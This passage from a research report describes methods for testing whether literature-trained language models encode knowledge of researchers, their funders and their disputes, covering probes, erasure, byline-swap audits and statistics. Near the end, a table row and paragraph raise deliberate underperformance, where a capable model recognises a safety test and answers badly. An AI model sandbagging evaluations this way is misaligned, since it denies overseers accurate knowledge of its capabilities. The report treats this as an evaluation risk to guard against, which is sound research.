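Laubrock suspected that the difference came from the training data, which contained thousands of true-or-false questions but apparently none about human or AI authorship. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned another model, OLMo 2, on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. On the newspaper segments, d′ rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chat messages, it fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21, because some features that are typical of AI writing in news are typical of human writing in chats.

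An assistant built from a literature-trained model could have a similar gap. If it answers that it can't tell which laboratory wrote a paper, its representation may still contain the laboratory's identity, and its scientific predictions may still depend on that information. Laubrock's results don't show how often this would happen with named researchers.

### A test for a literature-trained model

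The neuroscience GPT-2 would suit a direct test, with BrainBench as the scientific task. The tester would need new cases in the same format, built from abstracts published after 2022 by laboratories that study the same questions. Before running the test, the tester should use topic-matched probes to confirm that the laboratory can be identified from the model's representations.

The tester would then use LEACE to erase information about the laboratory within each topic, at every layer, fitting the erasers on papers that are not in the test. The tester should train new probes, including nonlinear ones, to measure how much of that information remains. If the model then picks the real result less often, and the drop is smaller when the erasers are fitted to shuffled laboratory labels, the model was probably using the laboratory to predict the result.

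BrainBench's 200 cases are too few to reliably detect a small drop in accuracy after erasure. Suppose erasure changes whether the model is right in 20% of cases, some for the better and some for the worse. The sampling error of the net change would be about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 percentage points, so a five-point drop could be due to chance. With 2,000 cases, the error would be about one point.

Erasure shows only whether the laboratory matters. To find out how, the tester could swap it. Suppose Ito usually reports that a certain drug improves memory, and Brandt usually reports that it doesn't. The tester takes two papers with the same drug, species and memory test, and gives Brandt's paper the part of Ito's representation that identifies the laboratory:

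$$h'=h_{\text{Brandt}}+\left(w\cdot h_{\text{Ito}}-w\cdot h_{\text{Brandt}}\right)w$$

Here w has length 1 and separates the two laboratories within the topic. If the model now favours the version in which the drug works, it is using the laboratory to predict the result. Copying the same component from another of Brandt's papers should have much less effect.

A negative result would mean little unless the test could detect a model that does use the laboratory's identity. The tester could train a second copy of the model on papers altered so that one laboratory always reports increases. The model is small, so this would take little compute. If erasing and swapping the laboratory's identity didn't change that copy's predictions, the tester would have to improve the method before drawing any conclusion about the original.

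## Behavioural tests and prompts that change only the author

Behavioural tests use only a model's outputs, so they don't require access to its internal activity. In the simplest tests, the tester asks the model who wrote a paper or has it complete a reference. In others, the tester changes the author's name or institution in the prompt, keeps the science the same, and measures how much the output changes.

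### Naming authors and completing references

Desai and colleagues found that general chat models can name many authors directly. Failures are harder to interpret because they may come from poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model to show what it knows. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older general model, which of ten people had written a blog post. It got 11 of 30 posts right when the prompt only described the task, and 26 when the prompt told it to ignore the topic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings.

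More elaborate methods can also give worse results. When Gloire and Mitra had one general model revise another's guesses, the suspect set contained the true author 54% of the time, compared with 62% for the best single model.

A model can also show that it recognises an author without knowing any names. Wen and colleagues collected 24,095 machine-learning papers by 1,500 authors and asked general models which papers were by the same person as a target paper. But when the candidate list is too long for a model to read, their method first discards the papers least similar in meaning to the target, so the result partly depends on topic.

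A base model can't follow such requests, but it can complete a reference. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) tested this on a model of the same name. Papers made up 83% of its 106 billion training tokens. Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, with about 1% from filtered web pages. The team replaced each citation in the text with the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, between special markers. They then gave the model a passage that stopped at the opening marker and checked whether it produced the right reference.

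| Model | Citations in arXiv papers | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.1% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 15.9% | 18.5% | 45.5% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 23.0% | 32.0% | 60.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 31.5% | 44.7% | 66.4% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 36.6% | 51.9% | 69.1% |
| Best search method | 8.2% | 30.9% | 17.3% |

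The first column of scores covers 1,869 citations from arXiv papers held out of training. For the other two columns, the prompt named a concept and the model had to cite the paper that introduced it. The smallest Galactica model is about as large as the neuroscience GPT-2, so the GPT-2 may recall few references even if its training data contain them.

These scores are weak evidence that Galactica has learned about people. The title comes before the surname, so a model that predicts the right title for the passage can usually add the surname from memory. The smaller versions were also biased towards popular papers, and Taylor and colleagues found some of this bias even in the largest one.

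### Memorisation and the age of test papers

Each time a reference appears in the training data, the model becomes a little more likely to produce its exact sequence of tokens, and after enough repetitions it can reproduce the reference. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked the general model GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references it gave, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched no known paper.

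Accuracy rose with a work's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the work appeared in the training data. Above about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at the lowest citation counts, but journals and page numbers only at much higher ones.

Full author lists are harder for models to recall than first authors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, a 2026 paper on invented references, general models got the author field right less than 14% of the time when asked for 15 references at once. GPT-4.1 recalled first authors well, and the difference is probably because one wrong name makes a full list wrong.

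Models can also invent plausible bylines from real names. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a reference to a nonexistent marketing paper that combined real researchers' names, the beginning of a real title and a real journal. A model that completes a byline with people from the right field therefore doesn't necessarily know who works with whom.

As with probes, test papers should be newer than the training data, so that the model can't have memorised their bylines. It may still have learned about the author from earlier papers, and the test is meant to detect that knowledge.

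A tester should check when each paper first appeared in any form, not just when it was published. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, could name the real authors for six of the ten papers in their test, although the journal had published all ten after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and media coverage had already linked the titles to the authors.

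Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until GPT-4o-mini could no longer name the authors. These changes make recitation less likely, but the model might still have recognised a paper without being able to name its authors. Laubrock found a similar gap between what models represent and what they answer.

### Holding the science fixed

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matching CVs under different names. Testers can do the same to AI models with counterfactual prompts, which are inputs that differ in a single fact. If s(x, b) is the score that a model gives paper x under byline b, the average effect of changing the byline on N papers is

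$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s(x_i,b_1)-s(x_i,b_2)\right]$$

Each paper appears under both bylines, so its topic, style and quality cancel out, which removes the topic confound that makes probes hard to interpret. But because the tester supplies the author's name, a positive result doesn't show that the model could have recognised the author from the text.

It also matters whether the prompt describes the author or relies on what the model has already learned about them. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) compared these two cases using four general models in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*. For the first, they added an invented CV, either impressive or unimpressive, to each of 500 abstracts. For the second, they attributed 1,000 abstracts to famous researchers, 20 from each of five fields, without describing them.

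Both changes shifted the scores. A CV can affect a model's score through its contents alone if the model has learned general patterns of what good CVs look like. A famous name can affect the score through its fame only if the model learned something about that name in training, so famous names are the better test of what a literature-trained model has learned about particular people. Sajeva and Merialdo also found that smaller models' scores changed less. If that holds for literature-trained models, most of which are small, testers should expect small effects.

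### The prestige audit

Howell and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, spread across the physical, biological and social sciences. They attributed each paper to 40 invented authors at four real universities, using names that signalled gender and ethnicity. Harvard and Stanford were the high-prestige universities, and Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, were the low-prestige ones in the same two states.

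GPT-4o-mini judged every combination 50 times on each of five prompts. As an editor, it gave a quality score from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject the paper without review. As a reviewer, it gave another quality score, wrote comments, and recommended whether to reject. Each prompt produced 80,000 responses with an author named (40 × 4 × 10 × 50) and 500 without, for a total of 402,500 across the five prompts.

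| Judgement | Effect of naming an author | Effect of a low-prestige university |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | +1.3% | −1.0% |
| Editor rejects without review | −0.03 points | +0.02 points |
| Reviewer's quality score | +1.0% | −0.6% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | −1.7 points | +0.5 points |

The reviewer recommended rejection 6.7% of the time on average, so a fall of 1.7 percentage points is about a quarter of the mean. Low-prestige universities lowered the editor's quality score in every field, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences.

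With 65 tests by field, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 96% even if no effect existed. Howell and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. All three drops in the editor's score remained significant after the correction. The effect of prestige on the reviewer's score remained significant only in the physical sciences, and its effect on rejections did not remain significant in any single field.

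Gender and ethnicity had average effects of 0.3% or less on the quality scores. But women fared worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones, by 0.6% of the reviewer's score and 1.6 points in recommended rejections. Both differences remained statistically significant after the correction.

The 1.7-point fall in rejections is less certain than one would expect from 402,500 responses, because it depends on the 500 reviewer responses with no author named. About 8% of those recommended rejection. If they were independent, their sampling error alone would be about 1.2 points, though it would be smaller if a few papers accounted for most of the rejections. The 1.7-point figure also seems to apply to the audit's reference author, probably a man with a typically White name at Harvard or Stanford. For the same man at a low-prestige university, the fall would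 be about 1.2 points.

The editor's decisions to reject without review are almost useless for this purpose, because the rejection rate stayed within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 10%. There were ten papers, so GPT-4o-mini probably rejected the same one nearly every time, whoever the author was.

### Newer papers and newer models

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports that affiliation had no effect when two general models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. All the papers were newer than the models' training data. The low-prestige universities were fictitious, so the test compared famous names with unfamiliar ones.

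| Model | No author | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The scores are out of 10. The gaps between high and low prestige are 0.8% and 0.7% of the average score, about the same as the 0.6% to 1.0% that Howell and colleagues found. The two studies' conclusions therefore differ more on whether to count the effect than on its size.

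Alharbi's models were also poorly suited to measuring the effect of changing the author. Given only the text, they gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Models that hardly respond to a paper's quality may also hardly respond to its author.

The best evidence for current models is Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). In October, Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four unpublished documents from 0 to 10. The prompt gave a filename that named a person, an AI model or no author. Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times. The table shows how much higher a document scored when it was "from Chen" than when it was "from Sergey".

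| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess article | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The averages are close to zero, but some of the individual effects are not, and they point in different directions. Repeating the question 152 times measures the effect on one document precisely but doesn't show what the effect would be on another. For Gemini, Popov reports a standard error of 0.016 for the average. If we treat the four documents as a sample of all documents, the standard error is about 0.12, nearly eight times as large. The prestige audit has the same problem because it collected many responses but used only ten papers.

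Popov then tested 90 AI-written texts with eight labels. Effects that were consistent across texts made up about 64% of the variation in the label effect for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini, but only 18% for Claude. The texts weren't research papers and the labels didn't name universities, so we can't tell from this whether current models favour papers from Harvard.

### A version for base models

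A base model can't be relied on to return a score out of 100. The tester can instead put two different bylines above the same abstract and see how much each one changes the probability of the reported finding. BrainBench's pairs of original and altered abstracts suit this well. Call the original abstract a⁺, the altered one a⁻, and the bylines b₁ and b₂. The measure is a difference in differences:

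$$\Delta=\left[\log p(a^{+}\mid b_1)-\log p(a^{-}\mid b_1)\right]-\left[\log p(a^{+}\mid b_2)-\log p(a^{-}\mid b_2)\right]$$

The first bracket is the model's preference for the real finding under one byline, and the second is the same preference under the other. Suppose the bylines give the same name, Ito, but different universities, and the log-likelihoods are:

| Byline | Original abstract | Altered abstract | Preference for the original |
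|---|---|---|---|
| Ito, Northern University | −412.0 | −415.0 | 3.0 |
| Ito, Southern University | −416.0 | −417.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Changing Ito's affiliation to Northern raises the log-likelihood of the original abstract by 4.0 and that of the altered abstract by 2.5. The shared increase of 2.5 may be because Northern publishes more on this subject. Only the remaining 1.5 is specific to the finding. It multiplies the model's odds for the original abstract over the altered one by exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

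The model prefers the original abstract under both bylines, so a test of BrainBench accuracy would miss the effect. Similarly, Howell and colleagues describe an audit of nine chat models in which biases that were faint in the final ratings reappeared in the underlying probabilities.

The tester should compare total log-likelihoods rather than perplexities. Perplexity averages over tokens, so if the altered abstract is longer than the original, a general shift caused by the byline will not cancel exactly.

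The closest precedent in a model trained on scientific literature is a test of stereotypes. Taylor and colleagues gave the largest Galactica model 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. It assigned the more stereotyped sentence a higher log-likelihood in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 69.5% for OPT, a general model. A model with no preference would score 50%. But the test only compares the two sentences' log-likelihoods, so a sentence could also score higher because its words are more common. Nobody appears to have tested a model trained only on papers by changing just the byline.

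The neuroscience GPT-2 may be the wrong model to start with, because its full-text training articles probably had no author lists. A model trained without bylines may not respond to one even if it has learned about the author in other ways. The tester could instead change something that appears in the body of the model's training papers, such as the university whose ethics committee approved the study, or the surname in "as we showed previously (Ito, 2019)". Gupta's model was trained on the raw source files of arXiv preprints, so its training data is more likely to have included ordinary bylines.

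### Controls

Adding any name can change a model's output. In Popov's first study, files labelled with a person's name generally scored higher than files with no author. This effect might also explain part of the fall in rejections in the prestige audit. A tester should therefore include bylines with invented universities. If the average size of Δ is 0.30 when the tester swaps Northern for Southern, and 0.28 when swapping one invented university for another, the model is reacting mostly to the change of words and very little to what it has learned about Northern.

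Names also differ in how common they are. Harvard must appear in far more papers than Bridgewater State, so an apparent effect of prestige may be an effect of how often the name appears. The tester should match names by number of tokens and, when the training data are public, by how often they appear in those data. A well-known university with a poor reputation would be a useful comparison, if one can be found.

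Paraphrases show whether the result depends on exact wording. "Ito, Northern University" and "a study from the Ito laboratory at Northern" should have similar effects. Popov's results show that such effects can be fragile. A filename crediting Claude raised the exam answer's score by 0.69 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the answer in a plain prompt. The label made almost no difference under a different software set-up, and it lowered the score by 0.28 when the model opened the text as an uploaded file.

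Finally, the test needs many papers. A base model's log-likelihoods are the same every time for a given input, so repeating a prompt adds no information. If Δ averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1 across papers, the standard error of its mean is about 0.32 with ten papers and 0.03 with 1,000, so only the larger test could detect the effect.

### Word association or a model of people

An effect that passes all these controls may still be an association between words. If Northern's papers often contain the word "increased", a Northern byline will shift the model towards the original abstract whenever the real finding is an increase and the altered one is a decrease. The difference in differences doesn't remove this effect, because the association is with the word that differs between the two abstracts.

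The tester can check this by expressing the same finding in opposite words. "The drug increased recall" and "the drug decreased forgetting" both mean that memory improved. If a Northern byline makes "increased" more likely in both kinds of sentence, even where it means more forgetting, the model has linked the university to a word. If the byline instead makes whichever word means better memory more likely, the model has learned something about what Northern reports, though this is still only a regularity in Northern's papers.

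A further experiment in the prestige audit points towards association. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, another small general model, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent academic post) far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. It also gave tenure to 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men, compared with national figures of 40.8% and 53.7%.

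GPT-4.1-nano seems to have grouped prestige with every other sign of success instead of learning how universities grant tenure. GPT-4o-mini may have marked down papers from Bridgewater State for a similar reason, although the audit did not test the two models on the same task. A stronger test of whether an AI has learned to model people would change something researchers have a reason to respond to, such as the study's funder.

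## Testing for knowledge of incentives and disputes

Papers often name their funders and list the authors' financial ties. They also show motives less directly, for example when the wording makes a weak result sound stronger than it is. Researchers have measured how some of these signs relate to published results, so a tester knows roughly what a model could have learned from them.

### What papers reveal about motives

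Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Their conclusions agreed with their results 0.83 times as often, so sponsorship is associated with how studies word their conclusions as well as with what they find.

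The association is much stronger when companies' drugs compete directly. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, which lowers cholesterol, with another drug. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high. The 95% confidence intervals are 4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions, so the direction of the association is much more certain than its size.

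Spin is reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when a trial's main result is not significant, about 60% of abstracts contain spin. In one of the paper's examples, two breast-cancer treatments did not differ significantly in how long they held back the disease. The researchers still concluded that their treatment was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it.

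A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. If they reanalyse their data until they get below that threshold, too many published p-values will fall just under it. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) found a jump at the threshold in late-stage trials by small companies. Significant results were also more common in large companies' late-stage trials than in their earlier ones, but almost all of the difference was explained by companies continuing only with drugs that had done well, which is sensible and doesn't distort the results.

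Unpublished null results leave no text to learn from, so a model could learn about them only indirectly, for example from papers about publication bias. One such paper, *Dealing with the positive publication bias*, reports that industry-sponsored trials in several fields were less likely to be published than academic ones.

Disclosures are often missing too. In Bero and colleagues' sample, 37% of trials disclosed no funding source. Funding statements tend to appear in the acknowledgements, which the neuroscience GPT-2's training articles probably lacked. A test for knowledge of funders should therefore use a model trained on complete clinical articles.

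### Changing the funder

To test for knowledge of incentives, a tester can describe a trial of drug A against drug B to the model and change only who paid for it. Comparing A's maker with B's maker is better than comparing a company with a public agency. Both makers are companies, so a general association between company funding and good results can't explain a difference between them. Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model.

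The tester should measure three things:

- Finding: how likely is the trial to report that A works better?
- Wording: if the results are fixed, how likely is a conclusion that favours A?
- Truth: once the trial has reported its result, how likely is it that A really works better?

The tester can ask a chat model these questions directly. With a base model, the tester can compare the log-likelihoods of different continuations, using the same difference in differences as for bylines. Yun and colleagues' pairs of abstracts, one with spin and one without, would suit the wording test. For the test of truth, one continuation could be that a large independent trial later found A "more effective", and the other that it found A "no more effective".

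Suppose A has a 50% chance of being better. The table uses invented reporting rates to show what a reader would expect if they understood the funder's influence.

| | Public agency pays | A's maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trial favours A if A is better | 80% | 95% |
| Trial favours A if A is not better | 20% | 60% |
| Expected chance of a result favouring A | 50% | 77.5% |
| Chance that A is better after a favourable result | 80% | 61% |
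| Chance that A is better after an unfavourable result | 20% | 11% |

When A's maker funds a trial, a favourable result becomes more likely but less convincing. Only a gap between what a model predicts the paper will report and what it predicts is true suggests that the model discounts for the sponsor's motive. A model that has learned only that sponsored trials get better results would predict more favourable findings without giving them less weight. Predicting more favourable wording isn't enough either, because a model can learn how sponsored papers are worded.

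The last row helps to distinguish discounting for incentives from blanket distrust. A company has little reason to publish evidence against its own drug, so an unfavourable result from A's maker should carry more weight than one from a public agency. A model that discounts all company results alike would give it less weight. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) similarly separates an AI agent's ability to tell when a user who is pressuring it is right from its general readiness to give way.

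To compare these shifts, a tester could borrow a measure from Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. If a result changes a model's probability from p₀ to p₁, its weight of evidence in decibans is

$$w=10\log_{10}\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

In the example, a favourable result counts for 6 decibans if it comes from the agency and 2 if it comes from A's maker. An unfavourable result counts for −6 from the agency and −9 from A's maker.

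Igoe and colleagues gave general chat models real results from cancer biology and genetics and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 75% of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. A tester should therefore rely on how a model's probabilities differ between funders and put little weight on any single probability.

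### How doctors respond to funding

People don't always trust a study less because of its funding, either. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed 393 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet their agreement that a drug company can influence study results averaged 8.0 out of 10.

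According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, physicians in an earlier experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues did have less confidence in trials that drug companies had funded. But *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) explains that those 269 internists knew the experiment was about funding. The Dutch psychiatrists did not, which may account for the different results. A tester should likewise ask a model directly what funders do, and also check whether it uses that knowledge without a reminder.

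### What general models do with motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested general chat models against a mathematical model of a rational listener. The listener assumes that a speaker values the combined reward

$$R_{\text{joint}}=\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

where R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's, and λ is how much the speaker cares about the listener. If λ is 0 and the speaker earns $1,000 for recommending a product, the recommendation says almost nothing about the product, because the speaker would have made it anyway.

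Wu and colleagues gave ten models recommendations from a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover, who stood to gain between $0 and $1,000. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with the rational listener's, and those of three small models at 0.29 to 0.61. They then gave three of the larger models 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, and every correlation was below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the best correlation to only 0.31.

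The models did better on the shortest YouTube transcripts than on the longest, which suggests they may struggle with research papers, where the funder may appear in one sentence out of several hundred. But these are older models, and newer ones may do better on long texts.

Yun and colleagues' test of spin also used chat models. Seven of the 22 specialised in biomedicine, but these were also built from general models. On average the models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But spin raised human experts' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it raised every model's ratings by more, even those of models that were good at detecting it.

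Some of that increase may be reasonable. In Yun and colleagues' example, the version without spin also adds unfavourable details, including figures for deaths, so the two versions contain different evidence. The abstracts also had no author names. The test therefore shows how models respond to flattering wording, but gives little evidence of whether they take into account why someone wrote it.

Two studies from 2026 included direct questions about motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) gave five general chat models a scenario in which a physician learns that a colleague is billing for services never provided. The models mostly ranked the physician's possible responses as people did. But on a six-point scale, they rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm the colleague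 1.07 points lower.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) looked for the cause in the chat version of Gemma 4 12B, a general model. They trained probes on short stories that stated a character's motive, then compared the probes' readings with the model's ratings. The readings and ratings agreed for self-interest and intent to harm, so the probes gave no sign that the model represented these motives more strongly than it rated them. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the readings.

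Wu and Shi also had the model explain in its own words why an employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers, or had kept quiet. The model gave a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was 7% or less.

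A chat model that never mentions a researcher's self-interest may do so when given a reason, so a tester should state what the researcher stands to gain. We can't tell whether a base model's judgments would be equally charitable. Wu and Shi also tested Gemma's base version, but its ratings varied too little for a useful comparison. None of these experiments used a model trained only on papers.

### From a regularity to a motive

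Cochrane's figures show how often sponsorship and favourable results occur together. A program could reproduce them by raising its estimate of a favourable result whenever it finds a company's name, without representing anyone's motives.

Industry-sponsored trials may get better results even if the sponsors' motives have no effect. According to *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, 88% of trials with a significant main result had industry sponsorship, compared with 74% of other trials. But 64% of the trials with a significant main result tested the treatment against a placebo or no treatment, compared with 40% of the others, and it is usually easier to beat a placebo than another drug. A model could predict better results for companies because it has learned which kinds of trial they run.

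Animal studies of statins break the usual pattern. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found an average benefit of 0.73 standard deviations in studies with industry funding and 1.99 in studies funded only by other sources. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry funding drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others. A model that predicts better results from companies would therefore wrongly predict a larger average benefit in the industry-funded studies, although it would correctly predict that their conclusions favoured the statin more often.

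Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies benefit from underestimating a drug's effect in animals, because this saves money on human trials of drugs that will never sell, and from overestimating it once human trials begin. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the companies' favourable conclusions. If the animal results had gone the other way, it would have been easy to invent a motive for that too. A tester should therefore write down what each motive predicts before running the model.

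Even a gap between what a model predicts a paper will report and what it predicts is true could come from a memorised rule, since many papers warn readers about industry funding. The table gives unfamiliar situations in which applying that rule and reasoning from the researchers' motive lead to different predictions.

| Situation | Prediction from a rule about company funding | Prediction from the researcher's motive |
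|---|---|---|
| The company gains if drug A fails | The paper favours A | The paper is less favourable to A |
| The company pays but can't learn the results or affect later funding | The usual bias towards A | Little or no bias |
| Ito wrongly believes that the funder makes A, when it makes B | The paper favours B, the funder's real product | Ito favours A |

The last case is especially useful because sponsorship statistics record who actually paid. If a model's predictions follow from Ito's mistaken belief about who paid, the model must represent something about Ito.

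A model can also be tested with weak evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains that a weak argument from a motivated speaker can backfire because a speaker with better evidence would have used it. If A's maker reports only a slight improvement on a minor measure, a model that accounts for the company's motive might become less confident in A, even though the result is positive.

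A model could have learned any one of these patterns from examples. If it gets several right with invented funders and unfamiliar rewards, it is much less likely to be relying on memorised rules.

### Predicting who will criticise whom

Papers also record conflicts between researchers, sometimes explicitly, as when a journal publishes a comment and the original authors reply. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used published p-values to study p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result is significant. They concluded that it is widespread but that its effect is weak compared with the real effects under study. Botella and Suero (2020) responded with a commentary under the same title, which began from the surprising similarity of the p-values across very different disciplines. A model trained on both papers could learn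 who disagreed with whom and about what.

Other traces are more ambiguous. A failed replication might come from a rival or from a former student who hoped to build on the work. Authors sometimes retract papers because of honest mistakes. Two groups may both claim to have been first because neither knew about the other. "In contrast to Ito (2019)" can be an attack or a plain description. Researchers may also cite a likely reviewer to please them, or leave out a competitor's work, and only a reader who knows the field would notice.

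To test for knowledge of disputes, a tester could collect critical comments published after the model's training data ended. For each comment, the tester would list the real critic and nine other researchers who work on the same question and had cited the comment's target about as often. A model that guessed at random would pick the critic 10% of the time.

A base model can rank the ten names by their log-likelihoods. Common names have an advantage, so the tester should compare each name's log-likelihood after "A critical comment on Ito's paper, by" and after "A paper that extends Ito's work, by". Researchers who work on Ito's subject should become more likely after both prompts, but a critic should gain more from the first.

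The tester also needs a baseline, such as a simple classifier that uses topic, past citations and co-authorship. Suppose the classifier identifies the critic for 25 of 100 comments, and adding the model's scores raises this to 35. If the scores corrected 15 of the classifier's answers and made five correct answers wrong, the ten-point gain has a sampling error of about 4.5 points. This would be fairly good evidence that the model has learned something about the dispute beyond topic and past citations, though a tester would want more than 100 comments.

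The model might still have learned only who has criticised whom. Adding past criticism to the floor would show whether it can also predict new disputes. The tester could then change the circumstances, for example by having Ito's next paper use the memory test Brandt trusts. A model that has learned only that Brandt criticises Ito would predict another attack, but one that has learned that their dispute is about memory tests should predict that Brandt will object less, or object to something else.

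## What a failure to find knowledge of people shows

A developer who wants to call a scientific AI human-free has to show that it contains no knowledge of people, and a test that finds none doesn't show this by itself. If a probe can't identify Ito's papers, either the model contains no knowledge of Ito or the probe missed it.

How much a failure counts depends on how often the test would succeed if the knowledge were there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some piece of knowledge, and the test never gives false positives. If the test finds such knowledge 60% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the chance to 29%. If the test finds it 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 5%.

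### Why a test can miss

| Reason | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak probe | The probe has too few training papers to learn 40 universities | Add papers and see whether the score is still rising |
| Wrong layer | The author signal is strongest at layer 6, and the tester probes layer 12 | Probe every layer, and choose one using separate papers |
| Nonlinear coding | Two numbers are each 1 or −1, and they match only for Ito's papers, so neither is informative alone | Add a small neural-network probe, with a control task |
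| Unfamiliar prompt format | A base model that has seen only "(Ito, 2019)" gets the question "Who wrote this?" | Use formats that occur in the training papers |
| Too few papers | The true effect is five points, and the test has 50 papers | Calculate beforehand the smallest effect the test could detect |
| Deliberate underperformance | A capable model recognises a safety test and answers badly | Train the model further on correct answers and test it on new questions |

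Deliberate underperformance is hardly a concern with the neuroscience GPT-2, because the model would have to recognise the test and have a reason to fail it. It is more of a concern with the powerful systems that the safety argument is about, and further training may not always expose it.

Probes are also limited because they read only activations. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that linear probes can miss information stored in the weights. In their example, probes did poorly on models that had undergone unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model), but carefully designed prompts could still extract the information.

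Asking the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, including some about who wrote a certain book, to three general chat models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and ranked the candidates with a linear probe. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

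### No successes in 300 trials

If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit on p:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

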